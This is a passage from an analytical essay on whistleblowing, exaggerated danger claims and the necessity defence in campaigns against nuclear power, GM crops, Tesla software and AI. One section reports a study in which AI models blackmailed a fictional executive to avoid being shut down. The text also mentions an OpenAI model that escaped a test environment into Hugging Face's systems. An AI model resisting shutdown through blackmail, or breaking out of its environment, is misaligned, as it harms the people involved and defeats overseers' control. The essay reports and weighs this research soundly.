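Neither could probably have happened without the leak, since hardly anyone outside the government had known what the agency was doing. But the new law covered only a small part of what Snowden revealed, and Congress renewed the agency's powers to monitor foreigners abroad in 2018 and 2024. The debate he started had wider effects than the law, as technology companies encrypted much more of their customers' data. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. The government objected that most of the files he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. He had left journalists to choose what to publish, so limiting the harm depended on their judgment and on their keeping the files secure.

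In 2021, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to The Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that on most other issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The figures were based on teenagers' own opinions, which can't establish how Instagram affected them.

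Haugen was very successful at starting a debate. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and dozens of American states later sued the company over harm to young users. She achieved less in Congress, where the Senate voted 91 to 3 in 2024 for a bill on children's online safety, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The European Commission had proposed its main law on online platforms nine months before the leak, so Haugen could at most have strengthened support for it.

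She also faced much milder consequences than Snowden. American law protects people who report suspected wrongdoing to the financial regulator, and she had lawyers who specialised in such cases. Snowden had no equally safe way to challenge a programme that a secret court had approved.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known leak from an AI company concerned the contracts it used to prevent criticism. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to former employees' shares. Vox then published company documents, some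 with his signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The signatures don't prove he had read every clause, but they made the company's position much harder to defend. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

No regulator had to intervene. OpenAI depended on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and they had good reason to care about a clause that might take away their shares. Giving in was also easy, because the company could drop the clause without changing any of its products.

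The documents showed that OpenAI had put pressure on people to keep quiet, but not what those people would have said or whether it was right. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the company over risks, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

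The signatories disclosed no secrets, so the letter was not a leak. They asked for a system in which fewer people would have to choose between leaking and staying silent.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Whistleblowers who report to a person or body named in the law can sue if their employer retaliates, but leakers give up that protection to reach the public directly. California, the European Union and the US Congress have set different rules for which disclosures are protected.

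| | California | European Union | Proposed US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Staff who handle the most serious safety risks; all employees if they report violations of the AI law | Employees, contractors, trainees and others with a work connection | Employees and, in the latest version, contractors |
| **What they can report** | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI law | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law |
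| **Whom they can tell** | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, federal agencies, members of Congress |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law |

California's law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues, who want broader protection, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If an employee had foreseen this and expected $200 million in damage, the risk would have fallen far short of the threshold, even though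 California's definition covers cyberattacks by unsupervised models. To be protected, the employee would have needed to show a violation of the law instead.

The protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who qualifies. An engineer who works on making training faster and notices a danger might not qualify. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis that lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

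The law does more to help people report within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must also update the whistleblower every month and report to directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in the complaint. The section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces doesn't list the press as a permitted recipient. An employee whose warning leads to no action can take it to the attorney general, but that section doesn't protect them if they take it to a newspaper.

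The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some people who go public. They generally have to report to an authority first and wait for it to act, but they can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that they would face retaliation. The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act obliges makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who says that the company is ignoring such a risk may be reporting a breach.

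In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report dangers, even if no one has broken the law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed versions of the defence bill by mid-October. An amendment proposed in the Senate would still have to win a vote there and survive negotiations with the House.

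Federal legislation could also have weakened California's law by overriding it. That looked less likely by December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

Retaliation is hard to prove even under a broad law. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees considering whether to speak up can tell who is right.

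### The laboratories' case for secrecy

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. Someone who copied a powerful model's files could run it without its safeguards, and a detailed account of how a safety test failed could teach attackers what to try. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that a researcher had taken its secrets to bring to OpenAI, a US rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

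Neither case involved a safety warning, and whistleblower protections wouldn't make such thefts legal, because they don't cover disclosures to competitors. These arguments support strict control of models and technical methods, but they can't justify OpenAI's exit agreements, which prevented people from criticising the company even with public information.

Security is a stronger argument against leaks to the press than against reports to a regulator. A journalist may not recognise which detail in a document is dangerous, and can't withdraw that detail once it is published. An official can read the whole document in confidence. But officials have to understand the document and be willing to act, and Silkwood had found that going to the regulator wasn't enough.

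Trust among staff is a less obvious reason for secrecy, and perhaps the most important one for safety. A safety team has to write down what could go wrong, including fears that turn out to be groundless. If its members expect a colleague to leak their notes, they may write less or invite fewer people to meetings. After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups. In 2025 current and former employees of Meta (formerly Facebook) alleged that its lawyers had discouraged researchers from recording risks to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied. If the allegation is true, the company responded to the leak by collecting less evidence, which would leave future whistleblowers with less to disclose. Confidential reports to a regulator are less likely to have this effect, because they don't put researchers' notes in a newspaper.

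## False and misleading claims about danger

Leaked documents and secret films tend to persuade people because they are authentic. Campaigners can also alarm the public with false claims, or with true ones that leave out something important. Only some of these claims are lies, although the campaigners' opponents often use that word for all of them.

Suppose a campaigner inspects 20 pumps at a reactor and finds that two leak. Telling a reporter that ten pumps leak would be a lie. Saying that the pumps are falling apart would be an exaggeration. Publishing photographs of the two leaking pumps without mentioning the other 18 would be selective use of evidence. If the campaigner had misread a gauge and believed that ten pumps leaked, saying so would be an honest error.

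Suppose two of 20 pumps leak, but a campaigner says that ten do. To prove that this is a lie, an accuser has to show that the campaigner knew the true number, perhaps from a notebook that records two leaks. An accuser can prove exaggeration by comparing the campaigner's words with the inspection results, but this doesn't show that the campaigner meant to mislead, since frightened people often overstate things sincerely. If the campaigner mentions only the two leaking pumps, an accuser who alleges selective evidence has to show that the campaigner knew about the other 18 and left them out although they mattered. An error looks more honest if the campaigner can explain how it happened and corrects it quickly, but a campaigner who keeps saying "ten" after learning the true number is lying from then on.

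### Why campaigners overstate

A warning of certain disaster is more likely to reach the news than a warning of a small and uncertain risk. Overstating a danger brings a group attention immediately and damages its credibility only later, if anyone discovers the overstatement. Listeners who feel misled by one group may also stop believing others with similar warnings.

Research on tornado warnings offers some evidence that people take warnings less seriously after false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. Those false alarms were honest errors, and people would probably be even less forgiving of a group they thought had deceived them.

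Exaggerating a danger can make people doubt the next warning, which matters more the graver the danger is. This is a reason not to exaggerate even when the danger is grave, though some campaigners may think a grave enough danger justifies it. The argument is less persuasive to an activist who thinks there will be only one chance to stop a technology, because that person has little reason to save credibility for later.

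### Muller's Nobel lecture

The geneticist Hermann Muller won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations. In his Nobel lecture on 12 December 1946, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold", meaning that no dose of radiation was too small to cause mutations. Regulators later adopted a similar assumption about cancer, the linear no-threshold model, which holds that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

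Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, accuses Muller of deceiving the audience. Calabrese, in *Societal Threats from Ideologically Driven Science*, describes buying hundreds of pages of correspondence to find out what Muller had known. He relies mainly on three documents:

- On 6 November 1946 Curt Stern sent Muller a manuscript by himself and Ernst Caspari. They had exposed fruit flies to low levels of radiation over a long period and found no significant increase in mutations.
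- On 12 November Muller replied that the paper was very important, that its results seemed opposed to earlier ones, and that somebody should repeat the work.
- On 14 January 1947, a month after the lecture, Muller wrote that the paper was good enough to publish but still needed repeating.

Calabrese argues in *Muller's Nobel Prize Lecture* (2011) that Muller took the findings seriously before and after the lecture, and so must have known that his statement in Stockholm was misleading.

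The letters show that Muller knew about contrary evidence, but not that he disbelieved what he told the audience. He had not yet read the manuscript closely in November, and a scientist who trusts earlier results may well ask for a repeat when a new one contradicts them. Robert Brent, a radiation researcher, recalled in 2015 that Stern had told a class about phoning Muller before the lecture and urging him to follow Caspari's data. That would strengthen Calabrese's case, but Brent published the recollection almost 70 years after the supposed call.

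Muller had other evidence, including an experiment by his student S. P. Ray-Chaudhuri that Carlson (2011) cites in *WHY IS A NOBEL LAUREATE BEING SLANDERED AS A LIAR?*. Flies that received 400 roentgens in 30 minutes had the same rate of mutations as flies that received it over 28 days. Calabrese objects that Ray-Chaudhuri controlled the temperature poorly and changed the strain of fly midway. Raman and Jha (2026), in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, reply that Ray-Chaudhuri repeated the experiment eight times with consistent results. The experiment is evidence that spreading out a dose doesn't make it safer, but it is weaker evidence that a tiny total dose does harm, because 400 roentgens is a large total dose.

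Muller's phrase "no escape" was too strong, given that he had just asked for a study to be repeated. On the documents alone, he seems to have exaggerated and left out an awkward result, but the charge that he lied remains unproven. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Carlson was Muller's student, and Raman knew Ray-Chaudhuri. Carlson complains that chemical and nuclear companies have funded Calabrese, who says about 80 per cent of his funding comes from the government.

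Muller's honesty doesn't determine whether low doses of radiation are harmful. *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, a reply to Calabrese's related charges against a 1956 committee, concludes that the evidence of the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear effect on mutations. Today's rules mainly concern cancer in people, which researchers study by following nuclear workers and others exposed to radiation.

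President Trump called the no-threshold model "flawed" in a May 2025 executive order. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, still kept the model because no agreed alternative was ready, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). The commission did propose dropping a rule that makes operators keep reducing doses already within legal limits.

The question is hard to settle because the estimated effect is small. The NRC calculated that receiving the maximum radiation dose allowed for the public every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. Among 10,000 people, that means about 2,035 cancer deaths instead of 2,000, and chance alone could easily shift the number by 40.

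### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 the French molecular biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats, divided into ten groups of ten males and ten females. Three groups ate different amounts of NK603, a GM maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. Three ate NK603 that had been treated with Roundup, three drank water containing Roundup, and one was the control. The researchers reported liver and kidney damage and more breast tumours in treated females. Females that drank the weakest dose of Roundup had the most tumours.

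Photographs of rats with enormous tumours spread around the world. Nicole (2012) reported in *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* that journalists who wanted to see Séralini's paper early had to sign an agreement not to contact third parties before publication. Séralini's team said this would prevent leaks, but it also kept critical experts out of the first news stories. A book by Séralini and a documentary about the dangers of GM food came out the same month.

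The small groups made the tumour results very hard to interpret, because the strain of rat often develops tumours without any treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all untreated females would develop tumours. A group of ten females has about a one-in-six chance of containing seven or more with tumours. With nine treated groups, the chance that at least one reaches seven is about four in five, even if maize and Roundup are harmless. With 50 females in each group, the chance that any treated group reaches 70 per cent with tumours falls to about 3 per cent.

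The European Food Safety Authority judged the study's design and statistics inadequate. In November 2013 the journal's editor retracted the paper as inconclusive, although he had found no fraud or intentional misrepresentation. The researchers republished it in another journal in June 2014 as *Long-term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize*. They wrote in that version that they had no reason to use 50 rats per group, as a cancer study would, because earlier work had pointed to liver and kidney problems instead.

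In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (2014), Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues blame the retraction on conflicts of interest. They report that three quarters of the comments the journal received in the first week came from plant biologists, several of whom held patents on GM crops. One critic, Richard Goodman, had worked for Monsanto, which sells NK603 and Roundup. He wrote to the journal to complain about the study, later joined its editorial board, and for a time sat on the subcommittee that asked for the study's raw data.

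The journal should not have let Goodman take part in reviewing a study he had already attacked. But the critics' interests don't change the fact that the study's groups were small. Séralini and colleagues have a better argument when they point out that Monsanto had also taken blood samples from only ten rats per group, in a 90-day study. They argue that if ten rats are too few to demonstrate harm, they are also too few to demonstrate safety. That is a good reason to do a bigger study, but not to believe the tumour results.

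Researchers then ran a two-year test of NK603 maize with EU funding. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion about the added value* sets out the plan, which followed international guidelines calling for at least 50 rats of each sex per group in cancer studies. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) found no harm from the maize. A French team that fed rats NK603 for six months also found no meaningful effects. These studies tested the maize, so they don't rule out harm from Roundup in drinking water.

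Kenya's government banned imports of GM food in November 2012, citing Séralini's study, and did not decide to lift the ban until 2022, nine years after the retraction. The editor's findings do not support a charge that Séralini lied about the data, and he and his colleagues point out that they never used the word "cancer" in the paper. But the pictures of tumours were likely to make people think of cancer, and the publicity made a weak result look alarming.

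### The oil in the Brent Spar

On 16 June 1995 Greenpeace announced that the Brent Spar, the installation Shell planned to sink, still held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Activists occupying it had taken samples from a pipe leading to the storage tanks instead of from the tanks. Greenpeace admitted the mistake that September and apologised to Shell. An independent survey then found up to 100 tons of oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Shell Underestimated Oil Threat* (1995). Shell's estimate of 53 tons was also wrong, though by far less.

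DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005) recounts that Shell had already given way on 20 June. Greenpeace had announced the false figure only four days earlier, after drivers had begun boycotting Shell's petrol stations, so it would very probably have won without the figure.

The mistake therefore did Greenpeace more harm than good. Hacke (2023) writes that Greenpeace lost the trust of supporters and the media, especially in Britain, and quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan's view that it damaged its own image more than Shell's. The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* was kinder about the apology, but warned that people would stop taking the group seriously unless it was more careful. European governments agreed in 1995 to a moratorium on dumping offshore installations, and despite the embarrassment they ratified a ban in 1998.

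### Tesla cars and child-sized dummies

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, which campaigns against unsafe software, released an advertisement showing Tesla cars running over child-sized dummies. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, said Tesla's driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving, would "indiscriminately mow down children", and demanded that regulators ban it. O'Dowd owns a company that sells software to the car industry.

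Two days later Tesla demanded a retraction. In Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), its lawyer called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent". She wrote that the software recognises children and that two Tesla models had avoided child dummies in independent tests. But those tests were of automatic emergency braking, so they couldn't show how Full Self-Driving would behave in the Dawn Project's test.

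Tesla also relied on a report by the news site Electrek that the software had never been on. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) reported that the Dawn Project answered with a sworn statement that the driver had activated the software as the manual instructed, and that O'Dowd refused to take the film down. The campaign also released data that cast doubt on Electrek's claim, according to *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*. Electrek (2022) then acknowledged that other footage showed the software running, but asked why the campaign had left it out of the advertisement.

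This makes fraud harder to believe, but the advertisement was still selective. Defenders of the Tübingen monkey laboratory similarly complained that the undercover film shot there was selective. Viewers need to know how many runs the Dawn Project made and how many times the car stopped. *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Tesla failed to stop in time in all eight runs of a new test in June 2025. That count is more informative than the advertisement, though the Dawn Project ran this test too.

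The campaign also exaggerated when it claimed that millions of people would die every day if Tesla's software drove unsupervised. Road accidents kill a little over a million people a year worldwide, so even two million deaths a day would be about 600 times the current rate.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled cars with the software after regulators found that it increased the risk of a crash. Hetzner (2023) reported that O'Dowd declared a partial victory. But the regulators' concerns included speeding and unsafe behaviour at junctions, not a failure to recognise children, and Tesla kept selling the software after updating it. Companies have also misled the public about risk. According to Senator Markey's office, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot, an older driver assistance system, deceptively.

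### Reports of AI blackmail

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic gave 16 AI models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced.

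Anthropic had reported a similar test that May. The news site TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. The article explained that the scenario was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline would probably picture a real engineer.

Some researchers criticised the research itself as well as the headlines. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They argue that some AI researchers are making the same mistake, and that they run too few control experiments and talk too much about human-like motives.

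In Anthropic's defence, it published the set-up, acknowledged that it was artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Artificial tests can also be useful, as when engineers crash cars on purpose to find out what fails. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent where it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, although what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

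The 96 per cent figure is the blackmail rate in one invented scenario, and nobody knows how often an AI system in a real office would face a similar situation. A campaigner who quotes it as the chance that an office AI will blackmail someone is exaggerating, and one who has read the report but leaves out that the company was fictional is using evidence selectively. Campaigners who want to show that AI can do harm outside an invented office have a better example in the OpenAI model that broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

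## Open lawbreaking and the defence of necessity

Some activists break the law openly, partly to get a court hearing for their claims about a danger. A campaigner who chains a company's doors shut and waits for the police will probably have to defend those claims to a prosecutor, a judge and perhaps a jury, while one who exaggerates the danger in an advertisement may never have to defend them.

Secret sabotage works, if it works at all, through damage and the fear of more damage. Saboteurs have to stay hidden, so nobody can question them. Open lawbreakers usually do much less damage, but they give their names, stand trial and use the trial to argue about the technology. They can call experts, try to force their opponents to testify, and address jurors who have to listen. Their willingness to go to jail is good evidence that they are sincere, though they may still be wrong about the danger.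 But the judge decides what the jurors hear. If the judge rules that the danger is irrelevant, the trial covers only whether the defendants committed the offence, such as trespassing.

### Sam Lovejoy's tower

In the early 1970s the electricity company Northeast Utilities planned to build two nuclear reactors at Montague, Massachusetts. It put up a tower about 500 feet high to record the weather at the site. Before dawn on 22 February 1974 Sam Lovejoy, who lived on a nearby farming commune, loosened the cables that held the tower and brought most of it down. He then flagged down a police car, got a ride to the station and handed in a written statement taking responsibility.

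Prosecutors charged Lovejoy with malicious destruction of personal property, which carried up to five years in prison. He defended himself, arguing that he had acted to protect the community and without malice. John Gofman, a scientist and leading critic of nuclear power, and the historian Howard Zinn testified for him. The judge ordered an acquittal because the tower was fixed to the ground, which made it real property in law, and the charge covered only personal property. The jury therefore never had to decide whether Lovejoy's argument was right.

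The acquittal therefore showed only that prosecutors had chosen the wrong charge. Northeast Utilities postponed the reactors several times and cancelled them in 1980. The loss of the weather tower probably contributed little to that decision, since American electricity companies cancelled dozens of other reactors in those years as costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected. Lovejoy had more influence on other protesters. Anti-nuclear groups showed a film about him, and in spring 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. One of the two reactors planned there still started up.

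### What necessity requires

The necessity defence is the legal claim that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The details vary between countries and states. California's courts require evidence on six points, according to the ruling reproduced in animallaw.info's *The PEOPLE, Plaintiff and Respondent, v. Wayne Hansen HSIUNG, Defendant and Appellant* (2026). Defendants must have:

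- acted to prevent a significant evil;
- had no adequate alternative;
- avoided creating a greater danger than the one they prevented;
- believed in good faith that the act was necessary;
- had reasonable grounds for that belief;
- not substantially contributed to the emergency themselves.

Many courts also explicitly require that the harm be imminent and that the defendant had reason to expect the act to prevent it. The hiker easily meets the requirements, but defendants who acted out of fear of a technology usually fail several of them.

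The first obstacle to a necessity defence is often the requirement that the danger be imminent. In 1977 protesters blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to stop workers from restarting it after a shutdown. Vermont's supreme court ruled two years later, in *State v. Warshow*, that radioactive waste and low-level radiation were long-term hazards, so the protesters had time to do something lawful about them. The court considered the danger of a sudden reactor accident too speculative.

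A statistical risk also makes it hard to show that the act prevented anything. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. A blockade that shuts it down for a day has about a one in 3.65 million chance of preventing one. The blockade makes sense only if it helps to persuade people to close the reactor for good, which lawful protesters can also try to do. In 1991 a US federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *United States v. Schoon* to hold that people who break one law to protest against a different law or policy can never claim necessity, partly because Congress could always change its mind, so lawful political action remained an alternative. The ruling doesn't bind state courts.

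Judges are also reluctant to let a jury overrule a legislature. New Hampshire's supreme court gave this as a reason for rejecting the defence in a 1978 Seabrook case, since lawmakers had already decided to allow nuclear power.

These rules are awkward for anyone who fears a technology that will be impossible to stop once it is obviously dangerous, because by the time the harm is imminent enough for a court, it may be too late to prevent. But without the imminence rule, anyone with a sincere fear about the future could invoke the defence, however mistaken the fear. A California court, quoted in Alexi's *How have courts interpreted the defense of necessity*, said that breaking the law to prevent a "future, necessarily speculative threat to life is the greater, not the lesser evil".

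Careful planning can weaken a defence of necessity. Wayne Hsiung co-founded an animal rights network whose members entered two California poultry farms in 2018 and 2019, filmed the birds and took some away. In April 2026 an appeals court ruled that he could not claim necessity, because the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which people facing an emergency don't usually have time to do. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court also objected that Hsiung had not used a state procedure for private complaints about cruelty, though he had already gone to the county prosecutor and the sheriff, who took no action.

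The court did overturn two of Hsiung's three convictions for a different reason. He should have been allowed to argue to the jury that he honestly believed necessity made his actions legal. Even if wrong, that belief could mean he lacked the particular intent those two crimes required. His conviction for refusing to leave private property stood, because that crime requires no such intent.

Defendants who are allowed to argue necessity can still be convicted. A court in New York State let people who had entered an energy company's fenced site in 2016 present the defence but convicted them, and the convictions were upheld on appeal, according to FindLaw.

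### The Norfolk acquittal

In July 1999, a group of 28 Greenpeace volunteers cut down part of a field of GM maize grown in a trial for the company AgrEvo at Lyng in Norfolk. One was Peter Melchett, a member of the House of Lords who ran Greenpeace in Britain. In April 2000 a jury acquitted the volunteers of theft but couldn't agree about criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of criminal damage that September.

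The volunteers relied on a defence in the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which is more generous than the general defence of necessity. It excuses people who damage property to protect other property, if they believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that their methods are reasonable. These beliefs only have to be honest. The volunteers said they were protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen.

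The defence suited their case unusually well because maize cut down before it flowers can't shed pollen. The act itself removed the danger they described, without a change in government policy. In an earlier case under the same law, a woman carried a hacksaw blade to cut the fence of an American military base in Wales. She argued that if the Americans left, the Soviet Union would have no reason to bomb the area and nearby homes would be safer. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1989 that cutting the fence was too remote from protecting any homes.

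Jurors don't give reasons, and their verdicts don't bind later courts, so the Norfolk verdict didn't establish that GM maize was dangerous or that other people could legally cut it down. The jurors may have believed the maize was dangerous, or only that the volunteers thought it was, or they may have disliked GM crops.

The British government continued its farm trials. The results, published in 2003, suggested that growing GM maize was better for wildlife than growing conventional maize, though the GM beet and rapeseed in the trials did worse. In March 2004 the government agreed to let farmers grow a GM maize from Bayer, which had acquired AgrEvo's business. Bayer gave up on the crop within weeks and blamed the government's conditions. The acquittal had embarrassed supporters of GM crops, but it came more than three years before this decision and probably had little direct influence on it.

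### Acquittals and reversals in France

French law excuses someone who does what is necessary to protect a person or property from a present or imminent danger, unless the response is out of proportion. In December 2005 a court in Orléans accepted this defence from 49 people who had destroyed Monsanto's GM maize, because it considered the spread of modified genes to other fields such a danger. An appeal court convicted them the following June.

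Such raids already had some scientific support. Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* (2003) reports that 700 French researchers signed a petition that year calling the sabotage an application of the precautionary principle, while 1,500 others asked the government to protect the trials. Under that principle, roughly, authorities shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against a serious danger. This is a poor basis for a necessity defence, which excuses private citizens only when the danger is already close. A person can consistently think that the government should have banned the trials as a precaution and that the activists had no legal right to sabotage them.

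Courts convicted José Bové several times for destroying crop experiments, but he went to jail for it only once. Kuntz records that he served about six weeks in the summer of 2003 before President Chirac pardoned him. Raiders disrupted 19 field trials that summer, and one explanation at the time was anger at his imprisonment. These raids were anonymous, so if that explanation is right, jailing a man who had acted openly led to more raids by people who hid their identities.

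In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the people who had uprooted the vines at Colmar, but for a different reason. It found that the government had made "a manifest error of assessment" of the risk when it authorised the field trial. Twelve heads of research institutions and universities protested. The finding is hard to reconcile with the membrane under the soil and the removal of every flower head, and scientific committees had repeatedly given the trial favourable opinions. France's highest criminal court overturned the acquittal in 2015 and sent the case to another appeal court.

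Even while the acquittal stood, it concerned only one permit and did not give anyone a general right to destroy GM crops. It also did not affect the research, which INRA had already abandoned.

### Stop AI

The founders of Stop AI had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI's members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. The police told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. They refused to move, and the chains were cut off.

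One of the founders, Guido Reichstadter, had claimed a "right of necessity" as he locked the doors. But KQED reported that the offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade could hardly have delayed any work on AI. The protesters also had an obvious lawful alternative, which was to demonstrate on the pavement. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who took part, said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Although extinction would be very soon on that timescale, one to three years is a long time when a court has to decide whether there was an emergency that day.

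Three of the protesters faced trial. They admitted what they had done and wanted jurors to hear about the danger from AI. In November 2025 a member of their defence team walked onstage during an interview with Sam Altman at a theatre and served him with a subpoena to testify. The subpoena made national news, but a judge quashed it in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial began, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She expected about 30 days in jail if convicted, and said she was willing to accept the consequences.

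Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, but in June 2026 it convicted her on all four charges, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

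ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury had not been convinced that the danger justified breaking the law. This doesn't mean the jurors thought AI was safe. They could have believed everything Russell said and still doubted that locking an empty office would help.

The jail sentence seems to have attracted more attention than the trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference on the morning the trial began. In August, media as far away as Israel reported that Kaufmyn was apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said that AI companies were risking everyone's lives. She also blamed the technology for surveillance, job losses, suicides and killings in Gaza. Listing many grievances may win over more listeners,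 but it would weaken a necessity defence, which requires a specific harm that the crime could have prevented.

OpenAI kept developing AI, and Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention to the city's legislators because they had the power to stop the companies. Other protesters continued to target OpenAI directly. In the week Kaufmyn went to jail, police removed 13 students who had occupied the company's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

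### Must disobedience be open?

Someone with no legal defence may still have been morally right to break the law. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), treated civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and his conditions for it follow from that. The act must be public because nobody can appeal to people in secret. It must be non-violent because people who feel threatened stop listening. By accepting punishment, protesters show that they are not simply exempting themselves from the law. Rawls also thought they should normally try lawful appeals first, and that the injustice should be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote.

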